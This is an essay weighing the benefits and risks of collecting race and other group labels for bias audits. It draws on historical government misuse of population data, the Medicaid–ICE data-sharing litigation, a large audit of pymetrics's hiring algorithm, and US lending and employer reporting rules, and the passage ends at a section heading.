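People who oppose collecting group labels argue that whoever gathers a record cannot control what later holders do with it. Their strongest evidence comes from governments. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population data in serious human rights abuses or tried to build systems that made such abuses likely. Six of the ten concern the Holocaust. Because Seltzer and Anderson were looking for abuses, their list cannot show how often population records lead to abuse.

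They sort data by how precisely it locates people.

| Kind of data | Example | What someone can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Named records | A register of names, addresses and religions | Find particular people |
| Small-area tables | The number of people from a group on each city block | Decide which streets to go to and how many people to expect |
| Large-area tables | The number of people from a group in each province | Argue for a policy, but rarely carry it out |

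### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands built a register to follow every resident "from cradle to grave". In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, praised it as a way to simplify local administration and help social research. Germany invaded in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the register, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the related identity cards helped the occupiers find people and deport them to death camps.

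According to Seltzer and Anderson, 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The register probably contributed to this difference, but the three countries also differed in how Germany governed them and how easily people could escape. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registering. But the refugees had already fled the Nazis and may have been quicker to hide, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

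After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register and the census. They kept the register, much as Rwanda later kept identity cards but took ethnicity off them.

### The 1940 US census

The United States had no population register, but its 1940 census had recorded race. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with their removal. The government later confined about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, in camps.

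The tables and maps named nobody, but they were still useful because the army was removing everyone of Japanese ancestry from whole districts and could plan this without knowing who lived at each address. The Dutch register was very dangerous for families in hiding, but a block map is much less useful for finding them.

Before the genocide, Rwanda's communes also sent monthly population counts by ethnicity to the prefectures and the capital. Seltzer and Anderson write that information from the communes' registration system helped in planning the killings, but that researchers have yet to establish its role in detail.

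In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that the Census Bureau had also released named records of Japanese Americans, but researchers later found some. According to Responsible Data, the Bureau gave 1940 census data identifying people of Japanese ancestry to the Secret Service seven days after receiving the request.

Congress set aside census law's promise of confidentiality in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942. An executive order that May set rules for releasing the records (the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee lists it among its documents on wartime confidentiality). Even before the bill reached Congress, the Census Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had indicated that he was willing to ignore the law so that defence officials could check information about individuals.

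### Burundi's demand for staff ethnicity

Governments can also demand labels that nobody has collected. In autumn 2018 Burundi suspended most foreign aid organisations and told them to register again. One condition was that their local staff meet a quota of 60% Hutu and 40% Tutsi, and the government wanted them to report their employees' ethnicity. Handicap International, a charity that works with disabled people, refused and closed its operations there.

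The demand extended a rule for state institutions to private charities. Its stated purpose, fair representation, resembled that of a bias audit, and the government could have checked the quota with totals alone. But to produce those totals, an organisation that had never recorded ethnicity would first have had to label every employee, in a country where people had killed one another over those labels within living memory. Because Handicap International had no such labels, it could refuse to create them, but refusing meant that disabled Burundians lost its services.

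### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, had publicly followed a policy of not using Medicaid data for that work. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid also told patients it would use their personal information only to run its health programmes. In June 2025, the agency began giving patients' data to ICE.

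A formal agreement the next month gave ICE access to records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the database included racial and ethnic information as well as names, addresses and birth dates.

A group of states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped ICE from using their data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal" that the agencies had made without considering how much patients had relied on the old policy. It did not treat the sharing itself as generally illegal.

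The agencies then wrote explanations for the new policy. In a second order that December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed them to share the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people in the country unlawfully. The list did not include race or ethnicity, and the agencies still could not share the records of citizens and permanent residents.

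The judge allowed this much because federal law entitles immigration officials to get information about foreigners' identity and location from any government agency's records. In the August order, the judge had already doubted that the Medicaid agency could keep its old policy if immigration officials objected. The agency may therefore never have had the power to keep the promise that patients relied on.

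The agencies soon went beyond what the December order allowed. In January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and another on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, a data-analytics company that runs an app showing ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport.

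After the government admitted the January errors, the judge told the health department not to share any Medicaid data from the suing states, according to Kozminski (2026), in *Administration Update*. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that on 3 September 2026 the judge ruled that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, and told the two sides to negotiate protection for others with temporary permission to stay. The lawsuit was still unresolved, and these limits cover only the states that sued. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with the homeland security department and other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

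State officials and health-care providers told the California court that frightened immigrants had left Medicaid and avoided emergency and preventive care. These statements supported one side of a lawsuit and do not give a national total, but the fear was reasonable.

ICE mainly wanted addresses, and neither order includes a finding that ICE used the racial labels to choose whom to pursue. The case is better evidence that officials repurpose records than that racial labels help them do it. But the labels were in the same database as the addresses, so ICE gained access to both.

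### Five risks of collecting labels for fairness tests

Andrus and Villeneuve describe similar dangers when organisations collect demographic data to make algorithms fairer. The first is loss of privacy, which can happen even when nobody asks people for a label. Facebook's advertising system inferred users' "ethnic affinity", and journalists reported in 2016 that advertisers could use this label to exclude people from seeing ads by race.

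Systems can also put people in the wrong category. Face-analysis software that assigns everyone one of two genders often mislabels transgender people and can never label non-binary people correctly. Bias tests can have the same problem. One common method estimates race from surname and postcode, using only six census categories. It puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together, so a program could reject most applicants from one small community without the auditor noticing if the rest of the category did well.

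Organisations may also use data in ways people did not expect. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN to help decide which rehabilitation courses and activities to offer prisoners. The program, trained on demographic data and criminal histories, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. In March 2020 officials told the federal prison service to use it to help choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the Covid-19 pandemic. This helped some prisoners leave dangerous conditions, but the scores also affected who had to stay.

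The fourth risk is that collecting data for fairness helps to justify wider surveillance. In an extreme case of such collection, Clearview AI copied what it said were more than three billion images from social media and built a face-recognition system for the police. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* notes that LinkedIn and Facebook complained this broke their rules, but by then Clearview already had the images. People who learn that an organisation has shared their data may stop supplying it. Many users of the dating app Grindr removed or withheld their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

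Finally, a category can become more rigid as organisations use it. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest this could happen on YouTube or TikTok, where software chooses videos partly from data about each user. If the software showed different videos to people it labelled as women, some might change their behaviour to fit or escape the label, and the software would learn from that changed behaviour. This is plausible, but they do not cite a measurement of it on either service. They think categories are less likely to become rigid in this way when an organisation uses labels only to test for unequal results.

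That distinction weakens several of the other examples too. Facebook inferred ethnicity for advertising, and Clearview wanted faces for identification. None of these companies had asked people for labels to run a bias audit and then used the answers against them. The examples show what companies do with sensitive data when they have a reason to, so they are a warning about audit data rather than evidence that auditors have misused it.

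### How far a developer resembles a state

A developer cannot set up roadblocks or deport anyone. It usually has labels for only some of its applicants, whereas a population register is meant to include everyone. A list of 200 labelled job applicants would be little help in finding members of an ethnic group in a large city.

A company that screens applicants for thousands of employers could accumulate millions of labels, along with current addresses and phone numbers. This would be close to a register, and the state could obtain it by seizing the company's computers or by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Officials can also buy data. Andrus and Villeneuve mention that ICE bought mobile-phone location data and used it to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

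Criminals and new owners can also obtain group data. In 2023 hackers stole data on about 6.9 million customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe and offered lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025 and sold its customers' data to a non-profit organisation led by one of its founders. These customers had wanted to learn about their ancestry and health, and most had probably not considered who might later own their data.

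The danger of an audit file also depends on what the government already has. If officials hold everyone's race in a health database, one employer's audit file adds little. In a country without official group labels, such a file could be the only list of who belongs to which group.

Such a file also puts people who refuse to give a label at some risk. Someone who obtains the names, addresses and labels of a few thousand people can train a program to guess the labels of millions of others from their names and addresses. Many of the guesses would be wrong, and officials who acted on them could also harm the people they had mislabeled.

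### Which safeguards survive a hostile government

Seltzer and Anderson describe five kinds of safeguard. They consider few of these absolute, but argue that each can make abuse more expensive and less efficient, which may save lives.

| Safeguard | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not recording the label | The Netherlands removed religion from its register after the war | The government orders a new collection or infers the label from other data |
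| Recording less detail | A survey of a sample, or swapping some answers between records | Results for small areas may still show where a group lives |
| Dividing the data | Separate files for names and answers | Someone gets hold of all the files and joins them |
| Confidentiality laws | American census law | Lawmakers suspend the law or officials ignore it |
| Professional ethics | Codes of conduct for statisticians | Staff put their orders or careers first |

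Laws and ethics are the weakest protection against a hostile government, because they depend on people the government can replace, pressure or persuade. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson studied, career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to motivate the people who cooperated more than racism, patriotism or fear did. Lentz and Dedrick were respected specialists who had the chance to show how useful their systems could be.

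Dividing the data protects it better if part of it is beyond the government's reach. One survey kept answers and identities in separate files and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order anyone to produce it. This would block a subpoena but might not stop a government that threatened the staff who had access.

Sampling gives more protection, because nobody can seize labels that were never recorded, and it works for many audits. In the earlier example of a biased screening program, 60 of 200 applicants from group A advanced, as did 440 of 800 from group B. Suppose the auditor had asked only a random quarter of the applicants for their labels, leaving 750 people unlabelled, and everyone asked had answered. A typical sample would show 15 of 50 people from group A advancing and 110 of 200 from group B. The auditor would still have found the problem,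 because the impact ratio would be about 0.55 and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 tries.

Sampling works badly for small groups. If only ten of the 1,000 applicants were from group C, a random quarter would include two or three of them, too few to test anything.

### Deletion and promises

An organisation that promises confidentiality still has the data, so the promise protects people only while every later manager, owner and government respects it. If the organisation deletes the data completely, nobody can recover it after a change of policy. The Medicaid agency could not have protected its patients this way, because it needs their addresses to run the programme, but an auditor can usually delete the labels after counting the results.

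Data has to be deleted before anyone else obtains a copy. In July 2026 the government admitted that the Medicaid agency had accidentally sent ICE the January file a second time. An ICE official told the court that staff had deleted the file. The official then reported that a wider search a day later had found half a dozen users who still had copies from January, and could not guarantee that ICE had searched for every version.

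The states also asked what the government had done to ensure that Palantir and other contractors had deleted the data. According to Joffe-Block, the government replied that it had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. But that would not have erased any copy that someone at Palantir had already downloaded. Once data has left the organisation that collected it, deletion depends on the recipient's word, so it is little better than a promise of confidentiality.

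Deleting labels early also limits what an auditor can check later. An auditor who keeps only each group's totals can still recalculate the impact ratio. But if the employer later argues that the gap came from applicants' addresses, the auditor cannot compare people from the two groups who live in the same area. Keeping a table by group and area would solve this, though it might identify people in areas with only one or two applicants from a group.

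The law can limit deletion too. American employers must follow record-keeping rules, and destroying a file after a court has demanded it can be a crime. An auditor who wants to delete the labels therefore needs to work out which totals the law requires, save those, and set a date for erasing the rest, all before anyone asks for the data.

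## A hiring algorithm audited with applicants' self-reported race

Keeping group labels puts people at some risk, but auditors can use the labels to find disparities that would otherwise go unnoticed. The hiring-software company pymetrics collected labels from many of the people it screened. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used them to examine about four million job applications. The software's results passed the four-fifths test across all positions combined, but at 82 individual positions it had adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning an impact ratio that was below 0.8 and statistically significant.

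### From games to a recommendation

Job applicants at pymetrics's client companies play 12 or 16 short online games, including one in which they pop balloons. Pymetrics designed the games to measure traits such as trust, altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Its software scores how applicants play and does not use their CVs.

To build a model for a role, pymetrics first asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff to play the same games. The employer chooses these people from its high performers, according to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an earlier audit of the company by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues. The model learns to distinguish their play from that of other people in pymetrics's database, then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. pymetrics recommends only those who score above 0.5.

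Bommasani and colleagues sorted applicants into two tiers on the company's advice, though some employers use three or five. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, so managers were unlikely to look at those the software did not recommend.

The data runs from December 2018 to December 2022. It covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. pymetrics supplied it under an agreement that allowed the company to remove confidential business information from the paper, but not to change or block the findings.

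### What the company did to prevent bias

The games contained no explicit demographic information, and the models never received an applicant's name, race, sex or age. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it also proactively removed bias from each of its algorithms to comply with the EEOC's rules.

Wilson and colleagues describe how pymetrics tested its models. An optional survey after the games asked players for their race and gender. From those who answered, the company assembled a test group, typically of more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group. Before an employer used a new model, developers ran it on this test group and calculated the impact ratios. If a ratio fell below 0.8, they tried a different selection of measurements from the games. If no version passed, they abandoned the model. The company therefore kept race out of the models' inputs but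 used it to choose between models.

Wilson and colleagues read the source code and concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed. Pymetrics funded the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, although the outside auditors say those four did not alter the methods or results. The audit covered only the tests pymetrics ran before it put a model into use.

A model could pass those tests and still produce unequal results later, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the test group. Suppose a bank's White applicants are more likely than its Black applicants to have worked in finance. The White applicants might then play more like the bank's own analysts, even if White and Black players in the general database score about the same.

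### The results for all positions together

Bommasani and colleagues first calculated selection rates for every application from someone who had reported their race.

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

The Black impact ratio is 52.5 divided by 58.3, or 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. The other groups pass too. These results agree with earlier research by pymetrics staff, who had reported combined results and found nothing that would normally prompt an investigation.

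But the American guidelines apply to each job separately, because an employer chooses among applicants for the same job. A hospital that hired only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal selection rates overall, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each position.

### The results position by position

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
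| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |

The correction matters because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will find some large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which requires stronger evidence to flag a position so that, on average, no more than 5% of flagged positions (about four of the 82) are false alarms.

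The 82 positions were a tenth of those tested, but they received 26% of Black applicants' applications because some of them were very popular. News reports sometimes confuse applications with applicants. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), for example, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but that share was nearly 31%.

If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 points.

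### How pooling hides the gap

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the effect in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
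| Warehouse job | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 205 of 400 (51%) | 0.93 |

An auditor who sees only the last row would pass the software, even though the warehouse's results do not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

Bana says they found roughly this pattern. But large reversals must have been rare, because only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Pooling can also hide a gap when no job favours Black applicants, if they apply more often to jobs for which the software recommends most people. Their overall selection rate then looks acceptable even though the software recommends them less often than White applicants for the same jobs.

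The study's figures suggest that at least one of these things happened. The 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.45% of all applications from Black people, so adding them would raise the Black selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, higher than the White rate. Results at the other positions therefore offset much of the gap at these 82.

Averaging the ratios from individual positions did not solve the problem either. The average Black impact ratio was 0.84, which still passes. Sorting positions by occupation helped little. In computing and mathematical jobs, eight of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, but the average ratio was 0.81. The average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, which had just eight positions.

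New York City's rules on hiring software do not require ratios for each position. In an example from the city's guidance, a vendor gives one auditor data collected from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read the accompanying calculation as merging all of the data. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.90 for software that has a ratio of 0.67 at its own company. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits published under the city's law and listed unclear pooling of data among the audits' main faults.

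The city's separate ratios for combinations of race and sex would change the results for Black applicants in the pymetrics data. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their particular group, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because splitting people into more groups makes it more likely that one small group will have a very high selection rate by luck, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

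### What the researchers needed labels for

Without race labels, the researchers could not have calculated any of these ratios. They could not have guessed race from surnames, because pymetrics did not give them any names. Reading the models' inputs would not have revealed the problem either, because a record of how someone pops balloons has no obvious connection to race.

The paper's other main finding, that some applicants are rejected from every position they apply for, did not require race labels. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. pymetrics stores each person's results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications, so applying to a second employer may not give someone a new chance. The researchers did need a code that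 linked each person's applications across employers. Such a code also carries a privacy risk, but it does not reveal anyone's race.

With the labels, the researchers could measure the racial gap but not identify its cause. Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, told Stanford University that the team does not know what causes the disparities. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For instance, someone who has been poor may take fewer risks with the balloons than someone who has always had enough money. Bana also suspects that many employers' current staff, whose play is used to train the models, are not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either.

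### Applicants without a label

Only 40.2% of the applicants had reported their race. The largest groups were Asian (16.8% of all applicants), White (14.2%), Black (3.6%) and Hispanic (3.0%).

Some of the others declined to answer, but many were probably never asked, because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. More than half of the applicants also have no recorded gender, which people usually don't mind stating, and pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed the survey. If applicants in this study completed it at a similar rate, employers' decisions account for a large part of the missing labels. An employer worried about what an audit might find can prevent one by not letting pymetrics collect the data, without refusing an auditor.

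The researchers also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which is the main reason they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. The 82 positions that showed adverse impact are 10.62% of those tested and less than 5% of the total, but nobody knows how many of the untested positions also had it.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact. Some of the unlabelled applicants must be Black or Asian people who applied to the positions already flagged, and some of the untested positions probably had adverse impact too. Small samples also make it harder for a real gap to reach statistical significance. Their argument is convincing for the number of people affected but less so for the percentages, which could be higher or lower among people without labels.

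Selective reporting could distort the ratios in either direction. Suppose 400 White people and 200 Black people apply for a position. All the White applicants report their race, and the software recommends half of them. Some of the Black applicants leave the question blank.

| | Black applicants recommended | True impact ratio | Black applicants who report their race | Impact ratio the auditor finds |
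|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real gap | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 | 40 of the 100 recommended and 80 of the 100 rejected | 0.67 |
| A real gap | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | 56 of the 70 recommended and 52 of the 130 rejected | 1.00 |

In the first row the auditor raises a false alarm, and in the second misses a serious disparity. A significance test would catch neither mistake, because it only measures how likely a gap is to arise by chance.

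The survey comes straight after the games, so applicants probably answer it before they know whether pymetrics has recommended them. This makes them unlikely to report their race out of anger at a rejection. But the games measure trust and willingness to take risks, and both could affect whether someone discloses their race to a prospective employer's contractor. Applicants' scores may therefore be related to whether they report their race.

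Selective reporting is still unlikely to explain the whole result. It could create a gap of 29 percentage points where none existed only if rejected Black applicants were more than three times as likely as recommended ones to report their race, and the most-selected group showed no such difference. It could more easily explain positions that fell just below the 0.8 threshold.

The racial categories that pymetrics offered applicants are the ones the US government uses, but the company screened people around the world, and London is the most common city in the data. "Asian" covers both a software developer in India and an American whose grandparents came from Korea. A model could treat these two groups very differently without the difference appearing in any of the ratios.

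Missing labels affect other audits too. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools audited under New York City's law could be breaking the four-fifths rule once applicants with no recorded race or sex are counted. Even if a published ratio above 0.8 is correct for the people who answered, the ratio for all applicants may therefore be below 0.8.

### What the finding leaves open

The study contains no evidence that pymetrics or its clients meant to disadvantage anyone, and the company's tests suggest that it was trying not to. pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that it kept checking models on real applicants after putting them into use, but they did not verify this. If it did so for each model, it may have seen some of these gaps itself, but nothing published so far settles whether it did.

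The study also does not establish that anyone broke the law, since adverse impact is only a reason to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap, which may also matter in court. American law does not cover many of the jobs, and federal enforcement is changing. Bana says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that where the law does apply, the legal risk falls on the employer rather than the vendor. An employer that relies on a pooled audit when buying software may therefore be liable for a gap that the pooling hid.

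The researchers had no data on job performance, so they do not know whether the games predict it or whether the rejected applicants would have done the work well. If the games do predict performance, employers may have a defence for some of the gaps, but otherwise the software turned away thousands of Black and Asian applicants for no good reason.

Selection rates don't show which of these possibilities is true. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* proposes a measure that accounts for differences in risk between people, but it requires data on their outcomes, which employers normally lack for applicants they reject. Bana suggests that employers let a random group of applicants past the software and see how those applicants fare. With race labels for that group, an employer could also check whether the scores predict performance equally well for Black and White applicants.

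The study also examines only the algorithm's recommendations. Managers may have widened or narrowed the racial gap when they chose whom to interview and hire. The results come from one vendor, whose games work very differently from software that reads CVs, so they do not show how common such gaps are elsewhere.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026). The data agreement entitled the company to begin fixing any problems before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

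The agreement also required the researchers to encrypt the data, log everyone who had access, make no attempt to identify applicants and delete everything within a day of the agreement's end. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, five months before the findings became public. These rules protect applicants, but anyone who wants to recheck the results now needs pymetrics's permission.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their work may discourage other vendors from sharing data or collecting labels. pymetrics did both and got bad publicity for it. A competitor that has never asked applicants for their race may have larger gaps, but outside researchers could not detect them by repeating this study, because its records would lack the labels.

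## American lenders and employers with and without race data

Unlike Pymetrics, American lenders have had little choice about whether to collect race labels. Since 1976 they have had to ask mortgage applicants about their race, while a federal rule has generally barred them from asking people who apply for car loans, credit cards and most other credit. Comparing the two markets can therefore show what regulators are able to detect with and without labels. Large employers have reported the race and sex of their workers to the government since 1966, but in July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending those reports.

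### Why most lenders may not ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other protected attributes in every kind of lending. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to *Fair Lending* (2008), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, the Federal Reserve based them on the belief that lenders would be less likely to consider race or sex if they could not ask about it or write it down. This is the same idea as fairness through unawareness, applied to loan officers instead of software.

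The Federal Reserve treated mortgages differently because of specific concerns about discrimination in that market. In 1989 Congress went further and required many mortgage lenders to publish data on their applicants' race, sex and income. If someone applying in person declines to give their race, the lender must record it by sight.

In 1999 the Federal Reserve considered letting lenders collect the same information for other loans if they wished. After receiving more than 600 public comments, it decided against this in 2003 because lenders might use the labels to discriminate, and because the data would be unreliable if each lender collected it in its own way.

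Many of the researchers and regulators whom GAO interviewed doubted the first reason. A loan officer who meets a small-business owner can usually see the owner's race and sex, so a form would tell the officer little new. The Federal Reserve's argument is stronger for credit cards, which lenders mostly sold by post, and for decisions made by software without a face-to-face meeting. But lenders can keep labels from whoever makes the decision and still give them to an auditor.

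From 2003, Regulation B allowed lenders to collect group labels for a "self-test" of their own compliance, if they had a written method and stored the labels apart from the data they used for credit decisions. Regulators generally could not demand the results. Even so, regulators told GAO that very few lenders, if any, ran such tests, and banks said they feared that the results would be disclosed.

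### What regulators could detect

| | Mortgages | Most other loans |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' race | Lenders record and publish it | Lenders generally cannot ask |
| How examiners looked for suspicious lenders | By comparing denial rates and some interest rates at similar lenders | By guessing applicants' groups from names and neighbourhoods |
| What researchers could use | Yearly data from lenders | Surveys of borrowers, several years apart |
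| Main weakness in 2008 | No credit scores | No way to compare individual lenders |

Officials from four bank regulators told GAO that the mortgage data helped them decide which lenders to investigate. If one bank rejected far more minority applicants than similar banks in the same city, examiners could start there. They had no such data for other loans. One regional Federal Reserve Bank had written that, without it, its examiners could not check lenders thoroughly or properly review complaints of discrimination. GAO found that the agencies spent most of their effort on mortgages, partly because data on other loans was missing.

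Two studies of the 1998 round of a Federal Reserve survey of small-business owners found that lenders were about twice as likely to turn down Black-owned businesses for loans as white-owned ones. The gap remained after the studies accounted for credit scores, personal wealth, past bankruptcies and the type of business. But the survey covered only a few thousand firms about every five years, and its data came from borrowers, not lenders, so it could suggest that discrimination existed but couldn't help a regulator find the banks responsible.

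The published mortgage data included applicants' race but not their credit scores. Suppose a bank rejects 10% of applicants with strong credit and 40% of those with weak credit, whatever their race. Half of its 200 Black applicants have weak credit, compared with a fifth of its 800 White applicants. The bank will reject 25% of Black applicants and 16% of White ones. From the published data alone, an examiner cannot tell this bank from one that treats equally qualified people differently. Regulators therefore used the data only to choose which lenders to investigate, then examined those lenders' files.

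The mortgage and small-business loan markets differed in more than their race labels. Most mortgages follow a few standard designs, and the security is usually a house, which is fairly easy to value. Small-business loans range from overdrafts to long-term borrowing, and the security may be anything from a building to unsold stock. Small-business applicants would therefore be harder to compare fairly even if lenders had recorded their race. The government had also worried about mortgage discrimination before it required the labels, so mortgages might have received more attention anyway.

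GAO relied mainly on interviews, documents and earlier research, and did not count the discrimination cases regulators found in each market. Its report is good evidence that labels made suspicious lenders easier to find, but it does not measure how much discrimination went undetected in markets without them. Borrowers and the government could also detect discrimination without routine labels. Borrowers won settlements in several class actions that accused car dealers and lenders of charging Black and Hispanic customers more, and in 2007 the Justice Department brought and settled race cases against two dealerships.

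More than thirty years after mortgage lenders began asking applicants their race, regulators, researchers and others told GAO that they had no evidence of lenders using the data to discriminate. They attributed this largely to public reporting and regular inspections. Lenders who met applicants in person could have discriminated without the data, so this record is less reassuring about online lending, where lenders do not see applicants. It still counts against the fear that led to the ban, that recording race would itself cause discrimination.

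### The credit rules of 2026

In 2009 GAO again warned that missing race data limited oversight of small-business and other loans, and suggested that Congress consider requiring more data. GAO now lists that suggestion as implemented because Congress amended the mortgage-data law in the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010. The act also required lenders to collect data on small-business applications, including the owners' race and sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over Regulation B, did not finish the rules for this until 2023.

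In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Its new rule drops loan prices, the reasons for denials, and the detailed race categories that split broad groups such as "Asian" into smaller ones. Without prices, a Black-owned firm that borrows at 14% and a similar white-owned firm that borrows at 8% both appear only as approved. People GAO interviewed in 2008 warned that race labels for small-business loans would mean little without more information about each application. They also warned that every extra item would cost lenders money, and that borrowers would pay part of it.

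A rule the Bureau issued in April 2026 may matter more. It ended disparate-impact liability under Regulation B, which had made lenders legally responsible for neutral policies that disproportionately harmed one group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, or choose a proxy for race in order to do so. But if a scoring program rejects many more Black applicants because it relies on their addresses, a regulator using Regulation B would have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate.

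Mortgages have separate protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims.

| Type of loan | Does the lender record race? | Is the lender liable for an unjustified gap that it did not intend? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Yes | Not under Regulation B, but yes under the Fair Housing Act |
| Small-business loan | Yes for lenders that the Bureau's rule covers, but in less detail than planned | Not under Regulation B |
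| Car loan or credit card | Generally not | Not under Regulation B |

Mortgage applicants therefore still have both race labels and a law under which those labels can be used. At the federal level, applicants for car loans and credit cards have no such labels, and their only protection against discrimination is the ban on intentional discrimination, which is hard to enforce without labels.

### What large employers report

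Private employers with at least 100 workers, and some smaller federal contractors, file the main workforce report, the EEO-1, with the EEOC every year. It counts the men and women of each race in each of ten broad job categories, such as professionals or labourers. Unions, state and local governments and public schools file similar reports every two years.

The EEO-1 counts a company's employees without naming them, but it leaves out the applicants the company rejected, so it is not a bias audit. It is also slow to show changes in hiring. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, of whom 150 are Black, and replaces 100 workers each year. If 15 Black workers leave and a new screening program cuts Black hires almost in half, from 15 to eight, the Black share of the workforce falls only from 15% to 14.3% in the first year, and nobody reading the report would notice the drop in hiring.

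The reports are more useful for finding long-standing patterns. The EEOC has used them to identify disparities within particular companies and to guide investigations, according to *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. For example, the reports would show if a company had hundreds of Black labourers and no Black managers in a city where its competitors had many Black managers.

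On 21 July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending all of these reports, with public comment open until 24 August. The proposal had not taken effect by mid-September, when Becker (2026) wrote in *Does your employer discriminate?* that discrimination was about to become harder to detect. Becker notes that the data has helped EEOC staff find systemic discrimination and has led to some of the agency's largest settlements.

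### The majority's case against the reports

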